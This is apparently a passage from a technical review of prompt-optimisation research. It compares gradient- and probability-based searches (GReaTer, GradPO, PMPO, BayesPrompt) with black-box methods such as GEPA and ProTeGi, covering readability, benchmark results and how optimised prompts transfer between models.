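In *BayesPrompt*, Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026) argue that search without a penalty is badly posed, since a huge number of prompts can lead to the same answer. They instead treat the task as inferring which prompt probably came before a given answer. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a prompt given the answer is proportional to *P*(answer | prompt) · *P*(prompt). Taking logarithms gives the penalised loss above with *λ* = 1.

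They tested several searches on 371 questions, using a version of Llama 3.2 1B trained to answer them. Even with the penalty, GCG produced nonsense when it started from random tokens. For the answer "Roger Federer", it found "pua Federawre yakkenpreuddel". This is probably because turning nonsense into a sentence requires changing several tokens together, while GCG accepts only one change at a time. A single sensible word surrounded by nonsense may barely improve fluency.

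Nando Tezoh and colleagues trained a second model to work backwards from an answer to a question, and started each search from one of its questions. This made the penalised GCG prompts much more fluent but less effective at eliciting the answer.

Their own method starts the same way but uses no gradients. It repeatedly replaces, inserts or deletes tokens at random, drawing new tokens from a language model's predictions, and accepts or rejects each edit according to the combined probability. For Federer it found "who won the world's best men's player award in 2018 tennis wikipedia page". This is recognisably a question about a tennis champion, but the original question was who had won the most Wimbledon singles titles.

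A language model used to compare the prompts rated this method's version the most plausible in 329 of the 371 cases. The comparison favoured this method because the rival searches had all started from random tokens. When penalised GCG started from the same fluent text, it did roughly as well on the two measures that Nando Tezoh and colleagues optimised. Much of the improvement in readability therefore came from the fluent starting text.

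### GReaTer, step by step

Another approach is to offer the search only words that a language model finds likely. GReaTer, the method that Das and colleagues introduced, does this while also taking the model's reasoning into account. It uses the target model for everything and works as follows:

1. Start from a general instruction, "Use proper logical reasoning and think step by step", followed by a request for the correct answer. Pick a token position to edit.
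2. Give the target model an example question followed by the part of the prompt before that position, and list its ten most likely next tokens. Do this for five questions and keep the tokens that appear on all five lists.
3. For each training question, have the model write out its reasoning under the current prompt.
4. Append an extraction phrase that begins "Therefore, the final answer", and read off the probability of the right answer.
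5. Compute the loss, which is the negative log-likelihood of the right answer plus 0.2 times the perplexity of the prompt.
6. Run the model backwards to get the gradient for the candidate tokens only.
7. Take the three candidates with the largest predicted drop in loss, test each by running the model forwards on the training questions, and insert the best.
8. Move to the next position and repeat, for 105 steps in total. If the prompt has not reached a natural end, add another token. Return the prompt with the lowest loss.

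The gradient has much less influence here than in GCG, because the language model has already cut the list to at most ten tokens, and the gradient picks three of those. The prompt stays readable mainly because the search is restricted to likely tokens, which is why Das and colleagues consider the perplexity penalty less important.

To test whether the reasoning step matters, they ran the same search with the loss computed straight after the question and prompt. The two tasks were recommending a film and tracking objects as five people swap them. Without the reasoning, accuracy was substantially lower on both tasks for both Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. This makes sense particularly for object tracking, because a model that has to answer immediately can't work through the swaps. However, the test covered only two tasks, and the benefit may be smaller where models can answer well without reasoning.

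### What the gradient leaves out

Including the reasoning in the loss does not mean that the gradient covers everything the prompt does to the reasoning. Das and colleagues write the loss for one question as the cross-entropy between the right answer and the model's output on a sequence of four parts. In the notation used earlier, with *r* for the reasoning and *e* for the extraction phrase, this is

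*L*(*r*, *p*) = −log *P*(*y* | *x*, *p*, *r*, *e*).

Their point that only the prompt affects this loss, mentioned in the first section, is right in one sense, because a different prompt would lead the model to write different reasoning. But the model samples *r* before the loss is calculated, and *r* then enters the formula as ordinary input text. Backpropagation computes how the loss changes with *p* while every other input, including *r*, stays fixed. The gradient therefore measures how the prompt affects the answer the model draws from this particular reasoning, not whether a new prompt would lead to better reasoning.

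A user cares about the average loss over all the reasoning the model might write,

*J*(*p*) = Σ *P*(*r* | *x*, *p*) · *L*(*r*, *p*),

where the sum runs over every possible *r*. The prompt appears in both factors, so the product rule gives two terms:

∇*J* = Σ *P*(*r* | *x*, *p*) ∇*L*(*r*, *p*) + Σ *L*(*r*, *p*) ∇*P*(*r* | *x*, *p*).

Since ∇*P* = *P* ∇log *P*, both sums are averages over the reasoning that the model writes under the current prompt:

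∇*J* = E[∇*L*] + E[*L* ∇log *P*(*r* | *x*, *p*)].

GReaTer estimates the first term from one sample of reasoning per question and omits the second, which describes how to shift probability from reasoning that ends in a high loss to reasoning that ends in a low one.

For example, suppose the model reasons carefully half the time, with a loss of 0.1, and hastily the other half, with a loss of 2.0. The average loss is 1.05. Now suppose a new word in the prompt raises the chance of careful reasoning to 80% without changing the loss for either kind of reasoning. The average loss falls to 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 2.0 = 0.48. The first term of the gradient is zero, so the whole improvement of 0.57 comes from the omitted term.

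The omitted term may often be the larger of the two. Once a model has written "so there are seven objects", the extraction phrase mostly gets it to repeat "seven", and the prompt's wording can do little to change that. So an instruction such as "Use only addition" has to work mainly by changing the reasoning. The test without reasoning doesn't show how much the omission harms the results, because neither version of the search included the omitted term.

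A search could estimate this term by sampling several pieces of reasoning for each question and weighting the gradient of each sample's log-probability by that sample's loss. Reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO use the same idea to adjust a model's weights. But the estimate is noisy, and the extra samples would make every step slower.

GReaTer's forward check in step 7 may partly make up for the omission, but the published algorithm doesn't specify whether the model writes fresh reasoning for each of the three candidates or reuses the old reasoning. If it writes fresh reasoning, the measured losses include each candidate's effect on the reasoning, and the search can only go wrong by leaving a good candidate out of the top three. If it reuses the old reasoning, a word that makes the reasoning worse could still pass the check.

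### GradPO, step by step

*Two-Stage Prompt Optimization for Few-Shot Relation Extraction* (Chakma, Surdeanu and Blanco, 2026) uses gradients to choose where to edit a prompt and a language model to write the edits. The task is to judge whether a sentence expresses a given relation between two marked names, after seeing one example of that relation. The model answers "yes" or "no" without reasoning, so the omitted term doesn't arise.

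In the first stage, a black-box search writes a full prompt in ordinary language. Their method, GradPO, then refines it:

1. Compute the gradient at every token of the prompt, using a balanced set of training examples that the model got right and wrong.
2. Start from the tokens with the largest gradients and extend each one to the left and right for as long as the neighbouring gradients are also large. This produces short spans of up to a few tokens. Keep the top five spans (three for one of the two models).
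3. Mark the spans in the prompt and ask the target model for five replacements for each that preserve the meaning and fit naturally.
4. Try the replacements for the first span, score each resulting prompt by its loss plus a perplexity penalty, and keep the best five. Try every replacement for the second span in each of those five prompts, again keep the best five, and continue through the remaining spans.
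5. Evaluate the final five prompts on separate validation examples and keep the best.

With five spans, this beam search scores 5 + 4 × 25 = 105 prompts. It can find pairs of edits that work well together, whereas GReaTer changes one token at a time. The model also rewrites the prompt each time it inserts a replacement, so it can correct the grammar around the edit.

A large gradient at a token shows that the loss is sensitive to small changes there. GradPO tests which replacement helps by running the model on the new prompts, and doesn't use the gradient to predict this.

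### How readable are the results?

GReaTer's prompts for Llama-3-8B range from slightly odd to incoherent.

| Task | Part of the optimised prompt |
|---|---|
| School maths problems | "Use your knowledge reasoning and think step by step." |
| Counting objects | "Use only addition. Add think step by step." |
| Judging whether an argument is valid | "Use formal notation and and think step by step." |
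| Following directions | "I would like numbers assigned.. to.. To represent moving." |
| Working out who is lying | "Use only statement reasoning.Let step ick." |

Das and colleagues describe these flaws as occasional "minor grammatical issues" and an informal tone. That is fair for the first three prompts, which anyone could tidy up without changing their meaning, but too generous for the last, which later repeats "step out" several times. Another prompt, for a task about coloured objects, contains the phrase "which option best represents amu".

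The doubled "and" in the third prompt suggests where some of the errors come from. The prompt matches the starting instruction except that "formal notation and" replaces "proper logical reasoning". The new "and" fits well after "notation" but clashes with the "and" that was already there. GReaTer draws its candidates from the model's predictions given only the text before the position, so that step doesn't check whether a token suits what follows. The perplexity penalty should discourage such clashes but evidently doesn't always outweigh the gain in likelihood.

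Chakma and colleagues found a related problem in a version of GradPO that picked replacements by token probability. Near the start of the prompt, where it had little context, the model often proposed irrelevant words. They fixed this by giving the model the whole original prompt first.

GradPO's main version produces more readable prompts, largely because it starts with a readable one and changes little of it. Its prompts averaged about 282 tokens, compared with 283 before optimisation. Awkward phrases such as "query inquery sentence" still appeared, but a reader can work out what this one means from the surrounding text.

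Keeping the prompts readable lowered the score somewhat. Chakma and colleagues barred GradPO from changing key words of the task, including "relation", "query", "yes" and "no". Allowing those edits raised scores on the development examples further but risked making the prompt incoherent or inconsistent with the rest of the input. Neither team had independent readers rate the prompts, so the evidence on readability consists of published examples and the researchers' own impressions.

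A readable prompt can also mislead readers about why it works. Das and colleagues repeated their search for the film recommendation task from a deliberately bad starting prompt, "Use no thinking just feeling." The search produced a prompt that included "ONLY READING IS ALLOWABLE AND NO CHATTY CHAT OR EXCL." and scored 55%. From the usual starting prompt, it produced one about consulting film ratings that scored 56%, or one more correct answer out of 100. Someone reading the second prompt might conclude that thinking about ratings helps the model choose films, but the first prompt never mentions ratings and did almost as well.

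## Does white-box access find better prompts than black-box search?

White-box methods have beaten black-box search in most published comparisons, by several points on some reasoning puzzles but by almost nothing on school maths. However, these comparisons mostly come from people introducing a new white-box method, and the black-box searches usually used small optimiser models. The results are therefore good evidence of what gradients and probabilities can do for a small model working alone, but weaker evidence of how white-box search compares with the best black-box search.

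### GReaTer against four black-box searches

Das and colleagues compared GReaTer with APE, ProTeGi, TextGrad and PE2, a 2023 method that improves the request sent to the optimiser model. In the main experiment, the target model also served as the optimiser. They tested the methods on GSM8K, 21 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), and FOLIO, which asks whether a conclusion follows from a set of statements. The table gives accuracy in percent.

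| Method | Llama-3-8B: GSM8K | BBH | FOLIO | Gemma-2-9B: GSM8K | BBH | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step" | 79.6 | 62.2 | 58.6 | 88.6 | 71.7 | 65.0 |
| APE | 79.9 | 63.1 | 57.6 | 88.6 | 71.7 | 67.5 |
| ProTeGi | 81.1 | 62.7 | 58.6 | 88.6 | 72.3 | 63.1 |
| PE2 | 80.1 | 61.5 | 62.6 | 88.6 | 68.9 | 62.1 |
| TextGrad | 78.5 | 58.5 | 56.2 | 87.8 | 72.9 | 67.5 |
| GReaTer | 82.6 | 68.7 | 62.6 | 89.4 | 76.6 | 69.1 |

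GReaTer leads on BBH by 5.6 points with Llama and 3.7 with Gemma. Each BBH task had 100 test questions, so each task's score has a standard error of four to five points. The average covers 2,100 questions and has a standard error of about one point, so the choice of test questions is unlikely to explain these leads. On GSM8K the leads are 1.5 and 0.8 points, or about 20 and 11 questions out of 1,319, which could easily be chance. On FOLIO, PE2 tied with GReaTer with Llama, and the gap with Gemma is about three questions.

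The winning GSM8K prompt for Llama is GReaTer's starting prompt with "proper logical" changed to "your knowledge". The table has no score for the starting prompt, so some of GReaTer's small lead on GSM8K may come from starting with a better prompt.

The black-box searches barely improved on "Let's think step by step". The best gained 0.9 points on BBH for Llama and 1.2 for Gemma, and some scored lower. With Llama as the optimiser, ProTeGi and PE2 both returned that exact phrase for counting objects, tracking swapped objects and working out dates. These results fit earlier work, cited by Das and colleagues, which found that small models write poor feedback on prompts. Their experiment shows that gradients can improve a small model's prompt even when the model's own written criticism doesn't help.

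They also tested prompts written by larger optimiser models. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K and the average on five randomly chosen BBH tasks.

| Method and optimiser | Llama: GSM8K | Five BBH tasks | Gemma: GSM8K | Five BBH tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APE, GPT-4 | 80.7 | 62.8 | 89.2 | 67.0 |
| ProTeGi, GPT-4 | 81.1 | 59.8 | 89.3 | 69.8 |
| PE2, GPT-4 | 81.5 | 60.6 | 89.6 | 66.8 |
| OPRO, PaLM 2-L | 82.3 | 61.0 | 89.0 | 64.6 |
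| EvoPrompt, GPT-3.5 | – | 56.0 | – | 69.4 |
| GReaTer, the target itself | 82.6 | 71.6 | 89.4 | 75.4 |

The 8-billion-parameter model's apparent win over GPT-4 came from an uneven comparison, because GPT-4 had no access to the target models' mistakes. Das and colleagues took the rival prompts from earlier papers, which had optimised them for other models before Llama 3 or Gemma 2 existed, whereas GReaTer had optimised its prompts for the models in the test. Even so, PE2's prompt beat GReaTer's on GSM8K for Gemma. Nearly half of GReaTer's BBH lead over APE on Llama came from one task, tracking swapped objects, where GReaTer scored 70% and APE 50%.

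GReaTer's advantage probably comes largely from including the model's reasoning, because gradient access alone doesn't explain it. AutoPrompt and PEZ also use gradients but leave out the reasoning. On the same tracking task, AutoPrompt scored 38% and PEZ 35% for Llama, below all five borrowed black-box prompts. For Gemma, both scored 73%, within the range of the borrowed prompts.

On the film recommendation task, GReaTer took about 5 hours and TextGrad about 14. Das and colleagues argue that textual feedback generally takes more compute on hard tasks, because they assume that it puts every failed example into one long request, and the compute needed to process a text grows with the square of its length. ProTeGi avoids such long requests by showing the optimiser four errors at a time. GReaTer still needs 5,250 runs of the target model to write out reasoning for 50 training questions at each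 of 105 steps, not counting any tests of candidate tokens. GEPA's searches on Qwen3 8B used between 1,839 and 7,051 runs.

### PMPO against OPRO and EvoPrompt

PMPO, which uses token probabilities but no gradients, had a smaller lead. Zhao and colleagues tested it on Qwen2.5-14B against several black-box searches, including PromptWizard, which relies on a model's critiques. They also compared it with fixed templates such as step-back prompting, which asks the model to first consider the general principle behind a question.

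| Method | BBH average (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompt | 75.2 | 90.7 |
| Step-back prompting | 77.3 | 92.5 |
| PromptWizard | 72.8 | 88.2 |
| OPRO | 77.0 | 93.6 |
| EvoPrompt | 78.0 | – |
| APE | – | 93.9 |
| PMPO | 80.6 | 94.0 |

On GSM8K, PMPO answered about one more question correctly than APE. On BBH, it scored 2.6 points higher than EvoPrompt and had the best score, sometimes tied, on 11 of 23 tasks. Results varied widely by task. PMPO scored 84.0% on picking funny misspellings of names, against 68.0% for EvoPrompt, but 73.6% on working out what a pronoun refers to, where PromptWizard scored 89.2%. Step-back prompting, a fixed template, did slightly better than OPRO, so the black-box searches were not very strong baselines.

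Some of the test questions were probably also used for training. Zhao and colleagues describe training on up to 50 examples per task and testing on the rest, which would leave 200 test questions for most BBH tasks. But PMPO scored 0.984 on one such task, which would require 196.8 right answers out of 200. The score equals 246 out of 250, the size of the whole task. The listed test set also has 6,511 questions, which is all of BBH. If a prompt did five points better on the fifth of the questions it had trained on, its overall score would rise by one point. The competing methods' scores follow the same pattern, so they may have had a similar advantage.

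The ablation described earlier also weakens the case for choosing prompts by likelihood. Without masking, hard-example selection or the preference loss, PMPO scored 76.7%, below both OPRO and EvoPrompt. Its lead therefore depended on using probabilities to identify which parts of the prompt and which examples needed attention.

PMPO's largest improvement was on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to general requests with reference answers. The optimised prompts raised Qwen2.5-14B's win rate from 31.8% to 51.5%. The 31.8% baseline is the same model before optimisation, so the result doesn't show whether a black-box search would have done as well.

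Zhao and colleagues also present PMPO as more efficient than its rivals, but their comparison lists features instead of running times, so it doesn't show how much time PMPO saves. The comparison describes OPRO as producing one candidate at a time, although the original version produced up to eight per step.

### Gradients alone and as a second stage

Chakma and colleagues ran a harder test of gradient methods. They ran GReaTer and their own method, GradPO, for ten rounds from an ordinary written prompt and compared the results with three black-box searches, RPO, ETGPO and EvoPrompt. RPO rewrites prompts after reading examples of success and failure. ETGPO sorts many failures into categories, then rewrites the prompt in one step. The table gives F1 scores, in percent, on two datasets for recognising relations between names in a sentence.

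| Search | FS-TACRED: Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B | FS-FewRel: Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 11.3 | 35.6 | 25.3 |
| RPO | 28.3 | 11.7 | 36.3 | 32.2 |
| EvoPrompt | 24.5 | 10.1 | 35.9 | 35.2 |
| ETGPO | 28.3 | 13.1 | 35.0 | 35.2 |
| GReaTer | 24.0 | 9.9 | 36.2 | 32.0 |
| GradPO | 24.4 | 10.0 | 37.0 | 32.7 |

A black-box search came first in three of the four columns. GradPO came first in the other by 0.7 points, which is about the size of the variation between test runs. On FS-TACRED, the gradient searches hardly helped Qwen and made Gemma perform worse.

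Larger optimiser models explain only some of this. Most of the black-box searches used Qwen3-14B or Gemma3-12B, but RPO used Qwen3-4B to optimise its own prompt, because this gave better validation scores than the larger Qwen model. It still gained 4.3 points on FS-TACRED. A small model's feedback can therefore be useful, at least on this task and with a search designed for it. The starting prompt may have needed broad changes, which are hard to make by editing one token or short phrase at a time.

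Gradients were more useful once a black-box search had already found a good prompt. Chakma and colleagues refined 19 such prompts with GradPO, GReaTer and LPO, a gradient-free method in which the optimiser model reads some errors, then marks and rewrites short phrases. GradPO improved 14 of the prompts, counting those improved by either of its two versions, and its main version alone improved 13. GReaTer improved eight with one of the two versions tested and 12 counting both. LPO improved eight.

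LPO improved fewer prompts but often by more. In the FS-TACRED results, it raised one prompt's F1 from 28.3 to 31.9, the highest score, while GradPO raised the same prompt only to 28.9. LPO also achieved the highest score on FS-FewRel, 38.0. Its worst result was a rewrite that scored higher on validation data but lowered test F1 from 35.2 to 27.8.

If a user keeps the original prompt whenever validation shows no improvement, the average gain over all 19 prompts is 0.9 points for GradPO's main version, 0.4 for LPO and 0.2 for GReaTer. Without its one large failure, LPO's average would be about the same as GradPO's. These results support refining short phrases as a second stage, but the advantage of using gradients to choose the phrases is small and may depend on a single prompt.

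The methods used similar amounts of compute. In the largest Qwen setting, each round tested five prompts on the validation set, which took 225,000 calls to the target model. GradPO's search added 23,100 calls and GReaTer's added 5,500. These figures leave out backward passes and the requests used to generate the replacements, but validation probably accounts for most of the compute.

The best evidence that gradients save compute comes from Chakma and colleagues, who ran ten rounds of RPO, a black-box search, and then either ran ten more or applied one step of the gradient-based GradPO. The GradPO step gave a higher best score in three of four cases, such as 19.7 against 17.7 for Gemma on FS-FewRel. In the fourth, RPO reached 33.6 and GradPO 31.3. Testing one new prompt on the validation set takes 45,000 calls, so ten more rounds of RPO need about 450,000, compared with roughly 250,000 for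 the GradPO step. The scores come from the same validation data that the searches used to choose prompts, so these leads might not hold on new examples.

### Lessons from image generation

In *On Discrete Prompt Optimization for Diffusion Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared white-box and black-box search on image generators at the same budgets. They searched for negative prompts, which list things the generator should leave out of a picture, to make the picture match the user's request more closely. For each word in the request, GPT-4 suggested up to five words with the opposite meaning, and the search chose among them.

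The gradient search gives each candidate word a probability and averages the words' embeddings, weighted by those probabilities. It uses the gradient to adjust the probabilities so that the picture fits the request better, then samples actual prompts from them. The generator builds a picture in 50 steps, and computing the gradient through all of them would take about 750 gigabytes of memory. The search therefore computes the gradient through only one step and estimates the finished picture from there.

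They tested the searches on 30 requests, repeating each four times. With few evaluations, gradient search did better than evolutionary search, but it levelled off sooner. They attribute this to drawing prompts at random from the learned probabilities, which is inefficient. A hybrid did best overall. It used gradient search to narrow the choice of words and produce a starting population of prompts, then used evolutionary search to improve them by testing combinations of those words on actual pictures.

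The gradient took little extra compute here, because it added only one backward step to the 50 steps needed to make a picture. A language model's backward pass takes at least as much compute as a forward pass, so a gradient has to save more evaluations to be worthwhile.

In Williams and colleagues' experiment on recovering the prompt behind an image, PRISM performed best overall. PRISM is a black-box search in which GPT-4o-mini writes prompts, sees the images they produce and revises them. It tried about 30 prompts per image, in six searches of five rounds each, whereas GCG tested 512 candidates at each of 3,000 steps. Williams and colleagues used FID to measure how far the new images were from the originals, with lower scores being better. PRISM scored 262 and PEZ 280, while the true prompts scored 210. A model that only captions images scored 270 without any search.

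PEZ and GCG maximised a score from CLIP, a separate network that compares text with images. Their prompts scored even higher than the true prompts, but the score was a poor guide to how similar the generated images would be to the originals. Williams and colleagues used CLIP because testing hundreds of candidates on the image generator at every step would have taken too much computation. PRISM evaluated images that a generator had made, and this rougher feedback was more useful than precise gradients of the CLIP score.

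### Are there comparisons with the strongest black-box methods?

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, compared GEPA with a search that uses probabilities. They looked for words to place at the start of the model's response, rather than an instruction to place before it. The target models, Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-14B, were base models, trained mainly to continue text.

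The search lists the 20 most probable openings of up to two tokens. For each opening, it samples 16 answers to each of 30 maths problems, then picks the opening whose answers agree with each other most, so it doesn't need the correct answers. GEPA, by comparison, used 300 problems with correct answers, and GPT-4.1-mini revised its openings. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Opening | Olmo: MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Qwen: MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
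|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2 | 12.0 | 72.2 | 10.1 |
| GEPA | 67.0 | 9.3 | 79.3 | 21.0 |
| Probability-guided search | 77.9 | 23.3 | 86.6 | 30.0 |

For Olmo, the search picked an opening consisting of a full stop, a blank line and "Okay". In a wider test of 500 openings, this opening ranked eighth, about one point behind the best. For Qwen, the search picked "Alright,". GEPA's 64-token opening for Qwen also began with "Alright," but continued with text about working carefully. It scored seven points lower on MATH-500.

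Olmo's training data explains its result, since "Okay" begins 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples. Starting with that word leads the model to continue as those examples do. Failed answers alone give an optimiser model little basis for suggesting "Okay", but the target model's probabilities place it among the likely openings. The search used those probabilities only to propose candidates, then chose between them by comparing written answers.

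This result probably doesn't extend far beyond base models, since models trained to reason do so without such a cue. GEPA was also used for a task it wasn't designed for, and it was run only once per target model. The compute was unequal too. The probability-guided search sampled 9,600 answers to choose its opening, while GEPA was limited to 5,000 runs.

No published study appears to compare a white-box prompt search with GEPA, or with a frontier optimiser model, at equal compute. Recent experiments with strong optimisers compare black-box methods with each other. *PrefPO* (2026) used GPT-5 as GEPA's optimiser and also tested TextGrad and MIPROv2, which searches over combinations of instructions and examples. *RLPE* (2026) ran GEPA and TextGrad with GPT-5.6 Sol. The white-box comparisons above used language models with at most 14 billion parameters.

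Researchers studying white-box and black-box methods are often working on different problems. *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation* (2025) calls gradient and probability methods infeasible for black-box interfaces, its main concern. People optimising prompts for a commercial model have no reason to test a method they can't use. But the two approaches could be compared on an open-weight model, since a frontier model can write prompts for it and a white-box search can use its gradients.

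### When is the extra signal worth using?

White-box search makes the most sense when someone has the target model's weights but can't use a stronger optimiser model, perhaps because the training examples are confidential. GReaTer's BBH results come from roughly this situation. The case for white-box search is strongest if the target can already do the task and needs a better approach. If the target lacks information, such as how a support agent should take a payment, a search that swaps likely tokens is unlikely to write the missing paragraph, but an optimiser model that reads the logs might.

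Someone with access to both the weights and a strong optimiser model could reasonably start with a black-box search, then try one round of gradient refinement. A gradient-free refiner such as LPO should get the same validation budget, since Chakma and colleagues' results show little difference between the two. Token probabilities can also help diagnose a weak prompt or propose candidates, even if the final choice is based on accuracy.

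A fair test would give white-box and black-box search the same budget in money or processor time, including the optimiser model's calls and the backward passes. It would also repeat every search several times, because one lucky rewrite can decide a comparison. It would need about 3,300 new test questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference at around 75% accuracy, treating the two sets of answers as independent. Using the same questions for both methods would reduce that number, but 100 would still be far too few.

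## Do optimised prompts work on other models?

People who can't access a commercial model's internals can optimise a prompt on an open-weight model instead, but this helps only if the prompt also works on the commercial model. A company that wants to keep its prompts when it replaces a model also needs them to work on the new one.

Published results are mixed. Some prompts that contain a general strategy for the task have worked well on a second model. Small wording changes have transferred much less reliably, and a prompt that greatly improves one model's performance can make other models perform worse.

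### How to measure transfer

The model used in the search is the source, and the model that later receives the prompt is the recipient. Let *A*(*p*) be the recipient's accuracy under prompt *p*. Let *p*₀ be the starting prompt, *p*_S the prompt optimised on the source, and *p*_R a prompt optimised on the recipient itself. Then

transfer gain = *A*(*p*_S) − *A*(*p*₀),

shortfall = *A*(*p*_R) − *A*(*p*_S).

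Suppose the recipient model scores 60% with the starting prompt, 66% with the prompt optimised on the source model, and 70% with a prompt optimised on the recipient itself. The transfer gain is 6 points and the shortfall is 4. The gain shows whether the transferred prompt is better than the starting prompt, and the shortfall measures what a new search on the recipient would add. The 66% score alone shows neither, because a strong recipient may do well with any reasonable prompt.

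When papers test a prompt on a model other than the one it was optimised on, they often compare it only with prompts transferred from rival methods. A method can win that comparison even if every transferred prompt performs worse than the new model's starting prompt.

### GReaTer's prompts

Das and colleagues ran GReaTer's prompts for five BIG-Bench Hard tasks, unchanged, on models other than the source model. They did the same with prompts from three black-box methods (TextGrad, ProTeGi and PE2) that had used the same source model, and with ProTeGi prompts written by GPT-4. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

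| Source and recipient | GReaTer | Best black-box prompts from the same source | ProTeGi, written by GPT-4 | GReaTer, optimised on the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B to Gemma-2-9B | 76.2 | 69.6 | 69.8 | 75.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B to Llama-3-8B | 64.6 | 59.0 | 59.8 | 71.6 |
| Llama-3-8B to Gemma-2-27B | 75.0 | 72.2 | 74.4 | – |

At least one study has compared white-box and black-box prompts in the same transfer test, and the white-box prompts scored highest each time. Each average covers 500 questions and has a standard error of about two points, so the 6.6-point lead on Gemma-2-9B is probably not luck, but the 2.8-point lead on Gemma-2-27B easily could be. On that model, GReaTer beat the prompts written by GPT-4 by only three answers.

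Prompts optimised on Llama showed no measurable shortfall on Gemma-2-9B, getting four more answers right than Gemma's own prompts. Gemma's prompts did worse on Llama, falling seven points, or 35 answers, short of Llama's own. Two tasks account for 28 of those answers: tracking swapped objects and identifying the sentence with its adjectives in the right order.

The comparison doesn't report scores for a starting prompt, but they can be worked out for two tasks, object tracking and object counting. On Llama, ProTeGi and PE2 both returned "Let's think step by step." for these tasks, so their scores on the Gemma models are the scores of that standard phrase.

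| Task and recipient | "Let's think step by step." | GReaTer's prompt from Llama | Transfer gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking, Gemma-2-9B | 68 | 85 | +17 |
| Tracking, Gemma-2-27B | 83 | 86 | +3 |
| Counting, Gemma-2-9B | 84 | 90 | +6 |
| Counting, Gemma-2-27B | 92 | 91 | −1 |

With 100 questions per task, only the 17-point gain is clearly more than chance. GReaTer's prompt brought the smaller Gemma model to roughly the level the larger one reached with the standard phrase. The larger model had less room to improve, which is probably much of the reason GReaTer's lead shrank there.

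The comparison shows that GReaTer's prompts were better on the new models, but not that gradients make prompts more portable. The prompts may have done better there because they were already better on the model they were optimised for. If one method finds better prompts for Llama, those prompts may well do better on Gemma too, even if every method loses the same share of its gain in the transfer.

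### GradPO's edits

GradPO, which uses gradients to choose a few short phrases to rewrite, had less success. When Chakma and colleagues exchanged prompts between Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, GradPO's edits still improved the prompts in only three of eight cases. The researchers expected this, because GradPO chooses its edits using one model's loss and gradients. Eight cases are too few to tell whether the edits do harm on other models or make no difference.

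GReaTer tested entire prompts, which contain whole strategies such as "Use only addition" for counting objects, whereas Chakma and colleagues tested only the last few edits to a prompt of about 280 tokens. The second test could not show whether the broader improvements from the earlier black-box search transferred. For the prompts in that test, the edits also gained only about one F1 point on average on the model they were optimised for, so random variation could easily hide any transfer.

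The tasks differ too. On BIG-Bench Hard, the models reason before they answer, and a strategy can improve that reasoning. In Chakma and colleagues' relation task, the model answers "yes" or "no" immediately. In about 95% of the test cases in FS-FewRel, one of their datasets, none of the candidate relations is present, so the score depends heavily on how readily a model answers "yes".

With the same starting prompt on FS-FewRel, Qwen found 44.1% of the true relations and Gemma only 18.6%. When GradPO refined prompts from two of the black-box searches for Gemma on that dataset, all four refined prompts made it find more true relations, but a larger share of its "yes" answers were wrong. In one case, the share of relations found rose from 26.7% to 35.7%, while the share of "yes" answers that were right fell from 35.1% to 30.2%. The edits seem to have corrected for Gemma answering "yes" too rarely,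 which would be the wrong change for a model that already answers "yes" often.

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence that models react differently to small changes of wording. To study when an open model can stand in for a closed one, they gave eleven models a passage and a true/false question, deleted one piece of the input at a time, and measured how much each model's log-odds changed. The log-odds are the log-probability of "true" minus that of "false".

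For a typical pair of models, the effects of deleting sentences on one model explained 45% of the variation in the effects on the other, compared with only 17% for deleting words. The sentences that matter are therefore moderately similar across models, but the words that matter are much less so. Deleting one word usually has a small effect, which is harder to measure reliably, and much of the deleted text came from the passage rather than the instructions. Still, the pattern fits the difference between GReaTer's strategies and GradPO's edits.

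GReaTer and GradPO tested transfer only to open-weight models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters. Neither tested transfer to commercial models, the case that matters most to people who use those models.

### Black-box prompts on eleven models

Chlenski and colleagues also ran the largest of these transfer tests. They used GEPA to optimise a system prompt for each of the eleven models, which ranged from Qwen 2.5 with half a billion parameters to GPT-4.1. The task, ANLI, is to decide whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it or does neither. They then tested each prompt on the ten other models, using 400 questions for each of the 110 combinations.

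Prompts optimised for one model lowered another model's accuracy by an average of 1.4 points from its baseline, or about six answers. The receiving models gave the same answer as before on 90.4% of questions, so a transferred prompt typically changed about 38 answers, and most of the improvements and losses cancelled out. Prompts could help when moved from one model to a second, but not when moved from the second to the first. Each search had only 20 steps, so the gains on the model each prompt was optimised for may also have been small.

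Even with an average near zero, prompts could push every model in the same direction on the same questions. To check this, Chlenski and colleagues took ten varied prompts from a search on GPT-4.1 and measured how much each one shifted every model's log-odds on each question. One model's shifts explained only 9% of the variation in another's, and 4% with the best prompts from the separate searches.

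The models' answers nevertheless agreed more under GEPA's prompts than under the baseline, with the shared variation rising from 39% to 48%. The extra structure in the prompts seems to have caused this, even though its effect on any one question was hard to predict from another model's results.

The most striking case is GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, whose log-odds shared 84% of their variation but whose reactions to a change of prompt had almost nothing in common. The lack of shared reactions is uncertain, because commercial interfaces return scores for only the most likely tokens. On ANLI, between 13.5% and 51% of the label scores from the hosted models were missing. Chlenski and colleagues generally filled such gaps with a low placeholder value, which may have hidden some shared reactions.

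They also looked at whether a borrowed prompt makes the recipient behave more like the source. Let ℓ_S and ℓ_R be the two models' log-odds on a question under the baseline prompt, and ℓ′_R the recipient's log-odds under the borrowed prompt. They calculated the correlation between

ℓ_S − ℓ_R and ℓ′_R − ℓ_R.

A positive value is supposed to show that the recipient moved towards the source. The average over sources was 0.71 for Qwen 2.5-14B, 0.43 for GPT-4.1 and −0.09 for Llama 3.1-8B.

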